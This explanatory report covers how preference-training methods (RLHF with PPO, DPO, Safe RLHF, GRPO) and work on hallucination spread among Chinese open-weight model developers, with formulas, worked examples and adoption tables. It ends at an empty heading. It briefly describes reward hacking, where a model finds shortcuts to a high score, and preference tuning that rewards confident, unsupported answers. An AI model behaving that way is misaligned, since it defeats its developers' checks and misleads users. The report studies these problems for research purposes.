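# How alignment techniques spread through China's open-source AI developer communities

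## Preference tuning, hallucination and China's open model developers

Chinese companies and universities build many of the language models that developers around the world download and adapt. Late in 2026, their models held most of the top places for popularity on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models and datasets, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). These models are open-weight, which means anyone can download, run and modify their parameters, the numbers that determine what a model produces for a given input. "Open source" in AI mainly means open-weight, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Few developers anywhere also publish their training data and code, as Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025).

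China's open model developers release technical reports, software and datasets along with model weights, and these spread methods for shaping how a model behaves. One group of methods trains a model on preferences and rewards, so that some answers become more likely than others. Another is meant to reduce hallucination, the production of fluent statements that are false or unsupported by the text at hand. Researchers call both "alignment", a word that has at least three meanings in China.

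### The stages of training

Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters so that it gives a high probability to each next token (a word or piece of a word), given the tokens before it. This stage is called pre-training. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Hangzhou company DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens. Pre-training produces a base model, which continues text but does not follow instructions. Some developers then train the base model in the same way on a smaller and usually specialised body of text, a stage that *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating base models, calls mid-training.

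Everything later is post-training. It normally opens with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model sees prompts paired with good answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to each token of the answer. The objective is nearly that of pre-training. What changes is the data, and there is far less of it: the developers behind the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) used fewer than 100,000 examples, and got their best results by mixing pre-training text back in, so that the examples supplied only about 60% of the tokens that counted.

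Imitation teaches a model what an acceptable answer looks like, but not which of two acceptable answers is better. Preference tuning teaches this through comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several answers to the same prompt, developers train a separate reward model to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly (*From Tokens To Agents*, 2026). OpenAI established this sequence with InstructGPT in 2022. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger (Lu, Fang and colleagues, *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models*, 2025). Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

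In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can replace the human judge by comparing an answer with the correct one or running tests on the software. Developers call this a verifiable reward, and many optimise for it with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a DeepSeek algorithm that scores each answer against other answers to the same question. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that people building reasoning models and agents often skip preference tuning.

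The order also varies. The Swiss model family *Apertus 1.5* (2026) went through reinforcement learning first and DPO afterwards. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and instruction following, each with fine-tuning and then GRPO. It merged them by distillation, in which a single student model generates answers and learns to match the specialists' probabilities. For tasks with no checkable answer, DeepSeek replaced the conventional reward model by having the model itself grade answers against written criteria, which required only a small set of human annotations. A lab can therefore train on preferences without DPO and with very few human comparisons, which makes the practice harder to trace from outside.

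### Hallucination

A false statement and an unsupported one are different faults. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary that says the US Food and Drug Administration rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the agency approved it in 2019. A reader with the article can catch this mistake without knowing anything about vaccines. The paper also gives an invented claim, "The Parisian Tiger was hunted to extinction in 1885", which has no source to compare it with, so a checker has to find out whether such an animal ever existed.

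Researchers use "factuality" for agreement with the world and "faithfulness" for agreement with the given text and instructions. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) adopts this division. A summary can be faithful but false, for example when it repeats an error in its source. If it adds a correct date missing from the source, the date is true but the summary is unfaithful. A hospital summarising patient records would still object to that addition, because nobody could trace where the date came from.

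*HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, defines hallucination differently, as a statement that conflicts with the model's training data or with the input. Under this definition, a model that names a former prime minister because its training data predates the change is out of date but has not hallucinated. The distinction is sensible but awkward to apply to open-weight models, since outsiders can rarely inspect the training data and have to use a stand-in such as Wikipedia.

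These choices affect what a reported improvement means. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) combines RAGTruth with tasks from HalluLens. RAGTruth is a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents, in which people marked the hallucinated words. One of the HalluLens tasks tests whether a model declines to describe things that do not exist, such as invented animals. A developer could do well on RAGTruth and make no progress on that task.

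Preference tuning can also make hallucination worse. Lu and colleagues describe a conflict between helpfulness and honesty, in which training for user satisfaction encourages a model to answer beyond what its data supports. If the people comparing answers favour a full, confident reply over "I don't know", the model learns to give the confident reply. Preference tuning can therefore raise or lower hallucination, depending on which answers are preferred.

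### Three meanings of "alignment"

In many technical reports, alignment means getting a model to do what its user wants. The alignment chapter of the *Index SLM Technical Report* covers only supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO.

Safety researchers use "alignment" to mean avoiding harm, which can conflict with being helpful, since the most helpful answer to a question about making a weapon is also the most dangerous. Lu and colleagues treat helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as separate objectives and put harmlessness first, as a filter that a request must pass before the other two apply. Chinese developers adopted this meaning early. In *CValues* (2023), researchers at Alibaba and Beijing Jiaotong University presented the first Chinese benchmark for human values, with separate tests for safety and responsibility. Most Chinese models did well on safety but had considerable room to improve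 on responsibility.

In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, directed developers to align their systems with "socialist core values". *Adversarial Alignment* (2026) measures this kind of alignment with a test covering sovereignty, human rights, religion, politics and ethnicity. An answer earns five points if it fully fits China's mainstream values and is written from China's perspective, and one point if it contradicts those values or contains false information. A low score could therefore reflect either a political deviation or a factual error.

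These aims overlap in places. *C-VARC* (2025), a corpus of Chinese value rules for training models, sorts its rules into national, societal and personal values. The national rules concern governance and collective goals, while the personal ones concern character and how people treat each other. Many of the personal rules would count as harmlessness in any country.

One algorithm can serve all of these aims. DPO takes a prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred, and trains the model to make that answer more likely relative to the other. The calculation doesn't depend on why the annotator preferred it. For a prompt about a territorial dispute, one annotator might choose the more informative answer, another the less inflammatory one, and a third the one that states Beijing's position. The code and settings could be identical, but models trained on each annotator's choices would behave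 differently.

Reward-based methods can also be reused for a different purpose. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) followed DeepSeek's recipe of fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, which DeepSeek had used to improve reasoning, to train models that judge whether AI agents act safely. An outsider can't tell what a lab aligned its model to from the name of the algorithm, and needs to see the comparisons, the labelling instructions or the reward.

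### Developers and platforms

Meinhardt and colleagues count more than a dozen Chinese organisations that release strong open models. In summer 2025, the newsletter Interconnects ranked 19 of them by their contribution to the open ecosystem in *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*, with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team at the top. The companies' strategies differ. Alibaba publishes models in many sizes and sells the cloud services to run them, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each concentrate on a single main line of models. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes ByteDance as releasing selected components and competing mainly through its products. Tencent put DeepSeek's models into its own apps before it stepped up its own open releases.

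Model names go out of date quickly. *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in November, and *China’s AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) covered the launch of MiniMax's M4 in December.

| Name | Kind | Part in the open ecosystem |
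|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Company | Qwen models in many sizes, a common base for other developers |
| DeepSeek | Company | V3, R1 and V4 models; originator of GRPO |
| Moonshot AI | Company | Kimi models |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Company, from Tsinghua University | GLM models |
| MiniMax | Company | Began with closed models, later released weights |
| ByteDance | Company | Seed research group: papers, datasets, selected models |
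| Tencent | Company | Hunyuan models |
| Baidu | Company | ERNIE models, closed until 2025 |
| Ant Group | Company, Alibaba affiliate | Ling models, under the name inclusionAI |
| Peking University | University | Research on safety and preference training |
| Tsinghua University | University | OpenBMB community: small models and software |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed institute | InternLM and InternVL models; OpenCompass evaluation tools |
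| GitHub | US platform | Code |
| Hugging Face | US platform | Models and datasets |
| ModelScope | Alibaba's platform | Models and datasets |
| Gitee | Chinese platform | Code |

### From Llama to domestic base models

Pre-training is the expensive part of building a model, so most developers start from someone else's base model. After OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, Chinese labs hurried to catch up, and Meinhardt and colleagues recount that many of them built on Llama, Meta's open-weight family, or on its architecture. Alibaba released the first of its own models in April 2023 and stronger ones through 2024. Both families were still in use in January 2025, when DeepSeek published smaller versions of its reasoning model, R1, and built some on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and others on Llama 3.

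R1 changed how other companies released their models. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* describes how open release went from a short-term tactic to part of the leading firms' long-term competition. Licences also became less restrictive. Alibaba had limited some sizes of Qwen 2.5 to research, but Qwen3's licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it.

Some groups with their own base models then switched to Qwen. Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL, which handles images as well as text, at first ran mostly on the laboratory's own language models, but Interconnects found that later versions rely on Qwen. Skywork, a Singapore-based developer, gave up pre-training and fine-tuned a Qwen model that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. By September 2025, 63% of new derivative models on Hugging Face were built on Chinese models.

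The dependence has since partly reversed. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, an account of a Hugging Face study. Many of these adaptations only convert a model to another format or fit it to particular chips, so the figure overstates how much American developers train on top of Chinese models. Some alignment research still uses Llama. AgentDoG 1.5, for example, fine-tunes a Llama model alongside three Qwen models.

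### Evidence that a method has spread

Nobody keeps a register of who trains with what. Researchers have to work from traces, and each kind leaves something out.

The most direct evidence that a developer adopted a method is a technical report that names it. *DeepSeek-V4* states that DeepSeek used GRPO with settings close to those in its earlier work, and there is little reason to doubt this. But developers choose what to disclose, and the labels they use can hide large changes. DeepSeek describes the V4 pipeline as largely the same as that of its predecessor, V3.2, yet says in the same passage that it replaced an entire reinforcement learning stage with distillation. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, observes that much of the literature still sorts methods by their historical names, although recent systems increasingly combine them.

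Merged code, which a project's maintainers have accepted into its main version, has a recorded date and author. Chi and Xu report a Huawei engineer's account of one such contribution, a plug-in mechanism for vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. A merge proves that the feature exists and that somebody thought it worth maintaining, but not that any lab trained a released model with it. Work inside a company's private software leaves no public record. Searches limited to GitHub also miss domestic sites such as AtomGit, which had more than 11 million registered users by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

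Counts of derivative models are hard to interpret. Hugging Face's spring survey (2026) counted more than 113,000 models built on Qwen, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. But most models on the site are hardly used; 华尔街见闻 reports that 85.6% have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. The count also depends on developers declaring which models they built on. Interconnects mentions accusations that Huawei reworked Qwen models for its Pangu series without disclosing it, which Huawei has denied.

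A model can also influence another that isn't derived from it, which a count of derivatives would miss. The Apertus developers used Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B as the judge in their preference tuning, so a Chinese model's judgments about which answers were more helpful shaped a Swiss model that shares none of its weights.

A legal requirement can apply to every company, including those that publish nothing, but it shows only what the government wants developers to do, not whether they comply. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) found that Chinese models tend to reinforce American values despite the regulator's directive, and suggests that they may inherit these values from mostly English text and from training methods designed in the United States. The text is the more convincing explanation, because an algorithm such as DPO carries no values until someone supplies the comparisons. However,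 a lab that borrows an American preference dataset along with the algorithm may well import American values too.

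## How human-preference training was adopted, from RLHF to DPO

Chinese labs that began training chat models on human preferences in 2023 used a method that OpenAI had already published. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, including the loss functions and the size of each dataset. The September 2023 reports on Baichuan 2 and Alibaba's first Qwen models cite that paper and describe the same order of steps.

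### RLHF with PPO

OpenAI began with a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors to rank its answers, four to nine per prompt. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons, so this is a quick way to collect them. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

The developers then trained a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and produces a single number, $r(x,y)$. They assumed that the probability of a person preferring answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

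$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Training minimises $-\log P$ over all comparisons. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change $P$, so a score means little by itself.

In the last step, the language model learns to maximise

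$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model has drifted from it. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting. The penalty matters because the reward model learned from answers that the starting model tends to give, so its scores for very different answers are unreliable. Without the penalty, the language model could drift towards strange answers that happen to score well.

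Ordinary gradient descent can't maximise this directly, since the model has to pick whole tokens before it receives a score. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) works by trial and error instead. The model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network, the critic, estimates at each token how well the answer is likely to turn out. Comparing the outcome with the estimate gives each token an advantage, $\hat{A}_t$, which is positive if things went better than expected. PPO then maximises

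$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big),$$

where $\rho_t$ is the token's new probability divided by its probability before the update. The clipping keeps each step small. Baichuan set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so its model gained nothing from making a good token more than 10% likelier in a single update.

PPO takes a lot of computing power because it uses four networks at once (the model in training, the frozen reference, the reward model and the critic) and generates new text in every round. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024), an account of preference training at Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, reports that training a 32-billion-parameter model this way takes 8 to 16 servers or more, each with eight A100 chips, for two to three days.

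### How Chinese labs adapted the recipe

Baichuan, a Beijing start-up, found that its reward model was much less accurate on hard comparisons than on easy ones. According to *Baichuan 2* (2023), the model picked the preferred answer 81.5% of the time when annotators had called it significantly better, but only 54.5% of the time when they were unsure. Baichuan also tried training the reward model on answers from open datasets and other companies' models, but this didn't improve its accuracy, so the company used only answers from its own models.

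Alibaba's results also suggest that preference data is hard to share. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes training a reward model on a very large set of comparisons and then on a better-annotated set of answers from Qwen models. The second step raised the reward model's accuracy on Alibaba's own helpfulness test from 62.7% to 74.8%, but lowered it slightly on a comparable test from the American company Anthropic, from 76.5% to 74.0%. When three annotators ranked answers to 300 Chinese instructions, the version of Qwen trained with RLHF still clearly beat the version with supervised fine-tuning alone, though it remained behind GPT-4.

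Hou and colleagues, who collected 221,866 comparisons, give the most detail about what went wrong. People tend to prefer longer answers, so a reward model can learn to reward length instead of quality. The team grouped the comparisons by the difference in length between the two answers, then balanced each group so that the longer answer was preferred in half of them.

Their second problem was the scale of the rewards. The reward model's scores varied widely between kinds of task, so a high score for a poem might mean less than a middling score for a mathematical solution. They therefore subtracted the reward of a reference answer to the same prompt, which made training more stable. GRPO uses a similar idea. To keep the model from losing earlier skills, they mixed in some ordinary fine-tuning. The resulting models won on average 15% more comparisons on Chinese tasks than the fine-tuned versions,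 and Zhipu put them into its public chat service.

Shanghai AI Laboratory was mainly concerned with reward hacking, in which a model finds shortcuts to a high score. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes running PPO in several rounds, each with new human feedback, so that developers could correct shortcuts after the model found them. To handle conflicting preferences, the laboratory also built a single reward model that changes its scoring criteria according to the conditions it is given.

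### Direct preference optimization

In May 2023, a Stanford group showed how to train on the same comparisons without reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result about the RLHF objective. For any reward $r$, the model that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),$$

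where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model is thus the starting model with every answer reweighted by its reward. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the equation can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model and its frozen starting point:

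$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big),$$

averaged over all the pairs. Here $h(y)$ is an answer's log-ratio. To compute it, divide the answer's probability under the model in training by its probability under the frozen model, and take the logarithm.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1. Partway through training, the log-ratio for the chosen answer is +2, so the model now gives that answer about 7.4 times its original probability. For the rejected answer it is −1, or about 0.37 times the original. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3. Since $\sigma(0.3)$ is about 0.574, the loss is −log 0.574, or about 0.55. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was 0.69, so the model has made modest progress on this pair. If the two log-ratios were swapped, the loss would be about 0.85 and the pair would have a larger effect on the parameter update.

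The loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. Log-ratios of −2 for the chosen answer and −5 for the rejected one also give a margin of 0.3, so a model can reduce its loss while the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was at the start. Other answers must then gain probability, and the comparisons contain no information about whether those answers are any good.

DPO removes the reward model and the critic, leaving only the model being trained and its frozen reference, and generates no text during training. *Yi* (2024), from 01.AI, another Chinese start-up, describes how saving and reusing the reference model's outputs brings the computing resources needed close to those for supervised fine-tuning. In Rafailov and colleagues' own tests, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single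 questions.

The drawback is that standard DPO learns from a fixed set of answer pairs, whereas under PPO the model keeps producing new answers and receiving scores for them. Another model may have written the answers in those pairs, or the pairs may stop being informative once the model has improved. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that wrote the answers as the reference model. If it isn't available, they fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use that as the reference to reduce the mismatch.

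A bigger problem is that DPO tends to lengthen answers. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) reports that it made them 15%, 22% and 64% longer on three datasets. Park and Ermon (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, link the problem to answers unlike those in the training data. They added a length penalty to the loss, which raised length-controlled win rates by up to 20%.

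Human taste explains some of this, as it did at Zhipu, but DPO's formula may also contribute. The log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a longer answer has more terms that can widen the margin. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) proposes correcting for this by sampling tokens instead of counting them all. Zhipu's remedy of balancing the pairs would also work for DPO, but it would leave any effect of the formula in place.

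### Which labs adopted DPO

Baichuan appears to have adopted DPO within months of its release. It began safety training with DPO, using a small amount of annotated data to fix specific weaknesses, and then continued with PPO. Labs sometimes revise their reports after publication, so the report's September 2023 date is more certain for Baichuan's use of PPO than for its use of DPO.

DeepSeek used DPO from the start, as the only preference stage described in the January 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM, its first general language model. Alibaba switched to DPO later that year with Qwen2, training first on a fixed dataset and then on fresh answers, with a reward model choosing the best and worst of each batch. The second stage addresses the problem of fixed data but brings back the reward model that DPO was designed to avoid. For Qwen2.5, Alibaba used DPO first and then GRPO.

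| Report | Date | Preference or reward training after supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| *Baichuan 2* | September 2023 | PPO, with DPO at the start of safety training |
| *Qwen Technical Report* | September 2023 | PPO |
| DeepSeek LLM | January 2024 | DPO |
| *Yi* | March 2024 | None in the fine-tuning chapter; training software supports DPO and PPO |
| *InternLM2 Technical Report* | March 2024 | PPO in several rounds |
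| Hou and colleagues (ChatGLM) | April 2024 | PPO and DPO |
| Qwen2 | July 2024 | DPO on fixed data, then on fresh answers |
| Qwen2.5 | December 2024 | DPO, then GRPO |
| *Index SLM Technical Report* | 2026 | DPO |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | 2026 | GRPO for specialist models, then distillation |

The table shows labs using PPO and DPO side by side, rather than cleanly replacing PPO with DPO. Alibaba moved from PPO to DPO, then combined DPO with a newer form of reinforcement learning. For *Yi*, 01.AI built a system that could run either method, but the paper's fine-tuning chapter describes only supervised training on fewer than 10,000 carefully edited dialogues.

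DPO was still in use in 2026, though in a smaller role. Index SLM, a small model, and the Swiss Apertus were trained with it, but DeepSeek, an early adopter, had dropped it. Two recent Chinese reports are too few to show what the whole field does, but the pattern makes sense. DPO takes little compute and suits questions of taste, while the leading labs now put most of their effort into reasoning and agent tasks, many of which have verifiable rewards.

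### Safe RLHF

When helpfulness and safety conflict, a single ranking forces annotators to decide which matters more. OpenAI told its contractors to prioritize helpfulness when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) at Peking University had annotators judge helpfulness and safety separately and left the trade-off to the training algorithm.

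Their annotators first check each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violation and self-harm, and mark it as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. They then rank the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. A detailed reply to a question about becoming a serial killer ranks high for helpfulness and low for harmlessness.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harmlessness rankings and safety labels train a cost model, $C$, whose score should be positive for a harmful answer and negative for a safe one. The algorithm can use the zero point to check whether the model is safe enough, which a ranking alone would not allow.

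Ideally no answer would have a positive cost. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues placed a limit on the average:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0.$$

A larger $d$ demands a lower average cost. To solve this, they turn the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

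$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big[ -\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big)\Big].$$

Each answer's score is effectively $R - \lambda C$. Suppose a thorough but harmful answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −1. When $\lambda$ is 0.5, the harmful answer scores 1.5 and the refusal 0.5, so training favours the harmful answer. Raising $\lambda$ to 2 changes the scores to 0 and 2, so training favours the refusal. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit and lowers it once the average cost falls below the limit, which gives helpfulness more weight again.

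Dai and colleagues tested this on Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They ran three rounds, and from the second round researchers attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on their evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 points higher for helpfulness on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess. The team also tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100, in place of the adjustable $\lambda$. Training with extreme weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and training with moderate weights improved the model less than the adjustable $\lambda$ did.

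These results are strong, but the starting point was easy to improve on because about half of Alpaca's answers were harmful. The evaluation also included a held-out tenth of the prompts from the team's own attacks, so the 2.45% partly measures resistance to attacks like those in training. A limit on average harm also allows a few very harmful answers if enough others are very safe. The experiments covered only single exchanges, while real users can press a model over many turns.

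The data came from a companion project, *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which released 333,963 safety labels and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two criteria. Several annotators judged each question-answer pair, so the labels cover 99,734 distinct pairs. Annotators agreed on the safety label about 82% of the time, but on the rankings only about 61–62%.

To test whether separate rankings helped, Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their trained models with the original Alpaca. The Safe RLHF model won 86% of comparisons on helpfulness and 83% on harmlessness, while a model trained on a single combined ranking won 65% and 69%. These results support using separate rankings, but the second model was also trained with a simpler algorithm, which may explain part of the difference.

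Safe RLHF was an original Chinese contribution, but much of its material was American. Many of the prompts came from Anthropic's published attack data, and the answers in the first release were generated by Alpaca. Chinese researchers designed the annotation scheme and the algorithm, and more than 70 annotators made the judgements, in English. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators' similar cultural backgrounds may narrow the preferences in the data. The licence permits only non-commercial reuse, so the dataset is easier for universities to use than for companies.

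Other researchers have built on the method. A Peking University dataset paper, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), uses the same training scheme, and *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends it to models that handle images. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists further variants, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average with a high-probability guarantee, and SafeDPO, which removes reinforcement learning.

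The commercial reports show less influence from Safe RLHF. Baichuan combined helpfulness and harmlessness in one reward model, and Zhipu asked its annotators for a single overall preference, although its paper (Hou et al.) cites Safe RLHF. None of the reports in the table describes a separate cost model, though a company may have used one without disclosing it.

### Where the preferences come from

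Collecting human comparisons is slow and expensive, so researchers soon began using strong models to judge answers instead. UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset from Tsinghua University, contains about 64,000 prompts, each with several answers scored by GPT-4. Developers can pair higher-scoring answers with lower-scoring ones and train a model on the pairs with DPO. This training matches human preferences only to the extent that GPT-4's scores do.

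UltraFeedback became a standard resource outside China. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Technical University of Munich and IBM, compared it with four other open datasets. Training on UltraFeedback raised a Llama model's average score over 14 benchmarks from 50.1 to 51.4 and a Qwen model's from 56.6 to 58.4. TuluDPO, an American dataset, raised both scores more. The researchers then combined the best examples from all five datasets into a new one, UltraMix. This dataset, which others can use to train models, therefore includes some of GPT-4's judgements from UltraFeedback, a Chinese university's dataset.

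Djuhera and colleagues also checked the pairs with a separate reward model. In UltraFeedback and three of the other datasets, it agreed with the stated preference only 70–80% of the time. This suggests that many pairs contain little useful information, perhaps because the two answers are almost equally good. It doesn't mean that a quarter of the labels are wrong, because reward models make mistakes too.

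Good preference data in Chinese has been harder to find. In *COIG-P*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) listed six earlier Chinese datasets, with between 3,000 and 344,000 comparisons each, and found that only one came with evidence from its creators that training on it improved a model. They then used DPO to train the same 7-billion-parameter model on five of the six and tested it on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark scored from 1 to 10.

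| Training data | AlignBench score |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.96 |
| Zhihu-RLHF-3k | 4.75 |
| CValues | 3.54 |
| Huozi | 4.75 |
| ZAKE | 5.11 |
| HH-RLHF-CN | 3.79 |
| COIG-P | 5.47 |

Four of the five older datasets made the model worse. The comparison is a little unfair to CValues, which is meant to teach safety and responsibility, because AlignBench mostly measures whether answers are useful. A model could lose points by becoming more cautious. The low score for HH-RLHF-CN, a Chinese version of Anthropic's dataset, is more informative for anyone hoping to reuse foreign preference data by translating it.

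Wu and colleagues built the dataset COIG-P without human annotators. They gathered 92,784 questions, many from Chinese sites such as Zhihu and Baidu's question-and-answer service, and had 15 Chinese and American models answer them. One of eight models, picked at random, then scored the answers to each question. The team kept pairs of answers whose scores differed by at least two points out of ten, which left about a million pairs. Three postgraduates checked 240 of these and approved 91%.

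Gains over the starting model ranged from 2% to 12%, with the smallest for Qwen2.5-7B, which had already been through Alibaba's own preference training. GPT-4o helped score the training answers and was also the judge on AlignBench, so some of the improvement may reflect its particular scoring preferences. Using several models as judges reduces dependence on any one company's model but makes the source of a preference harder to trace. COIG-P mixes judgements by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others, and those three postgraduates were the only people who reviewed the finished pairs.

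## Group relative policy optimization and its variants

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. GRPO removes PPO's critic but keeps reinforcement learning, whereas DPO removes both. DeepSeek had used DPO for its first general model, which came out a month before the paper. Many Chinese labs and several Western ones have since trained models with GRPO or a close variant.

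### How GRPO works

DeepSeek had two objections to the critic. It is usually about as large as the model being trained, so it takes a lot of memory. It is also hard to train to make estimates at every token, because the reward normally arrives only after the last one.

GRPO gets its estimate by sampling instead. For a question $x$, the model writes a group of $G$ answers, $y_1, \dots, y_G$, and each receives a reward $r_i$. An answer's advantage is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

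$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in the answer gets this same advantage. The model then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big],$$

averaged over questions. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, the clipping and the drift penalty do the same work as in RLHF with PPO.

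Suppose the model writes eight answers to a maths problem and two are right. A right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the two right answers more likely and those of the other six less likely. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

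The method is crude in that training reinforces every part of a correct answer, including any muddled detours. DeepSeek also tried a finer version, in which a reward model scored each step of the reasoning.

For its main experiment, DeepSeek used about 144,000 questions related to two English-language collections, GSM8K (school arithmetic) and MATH (competition problems), and sampled 64 answers to each. Accuracy on MATH rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. On CMATH, a Chinese test, it rose from 84.6% to 88.8%, although this stage of training included no Chinese questions. The rewards came from a learned reward model rather than from checking answers, so GRPO doesn't depend on verifiable rewards, though people often treat the two as a single invention.

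*DeepSeekMath* also reports that after GRPO, the model's most common answer was right more often, but the chance that at least one of many attempts was right did not improve. Researchers still argue about this finding. DeepSeek concluded that training had probably made the model favour correct answers it could already produce, without adding much to its underlying ability.

### DeepSeek-R1

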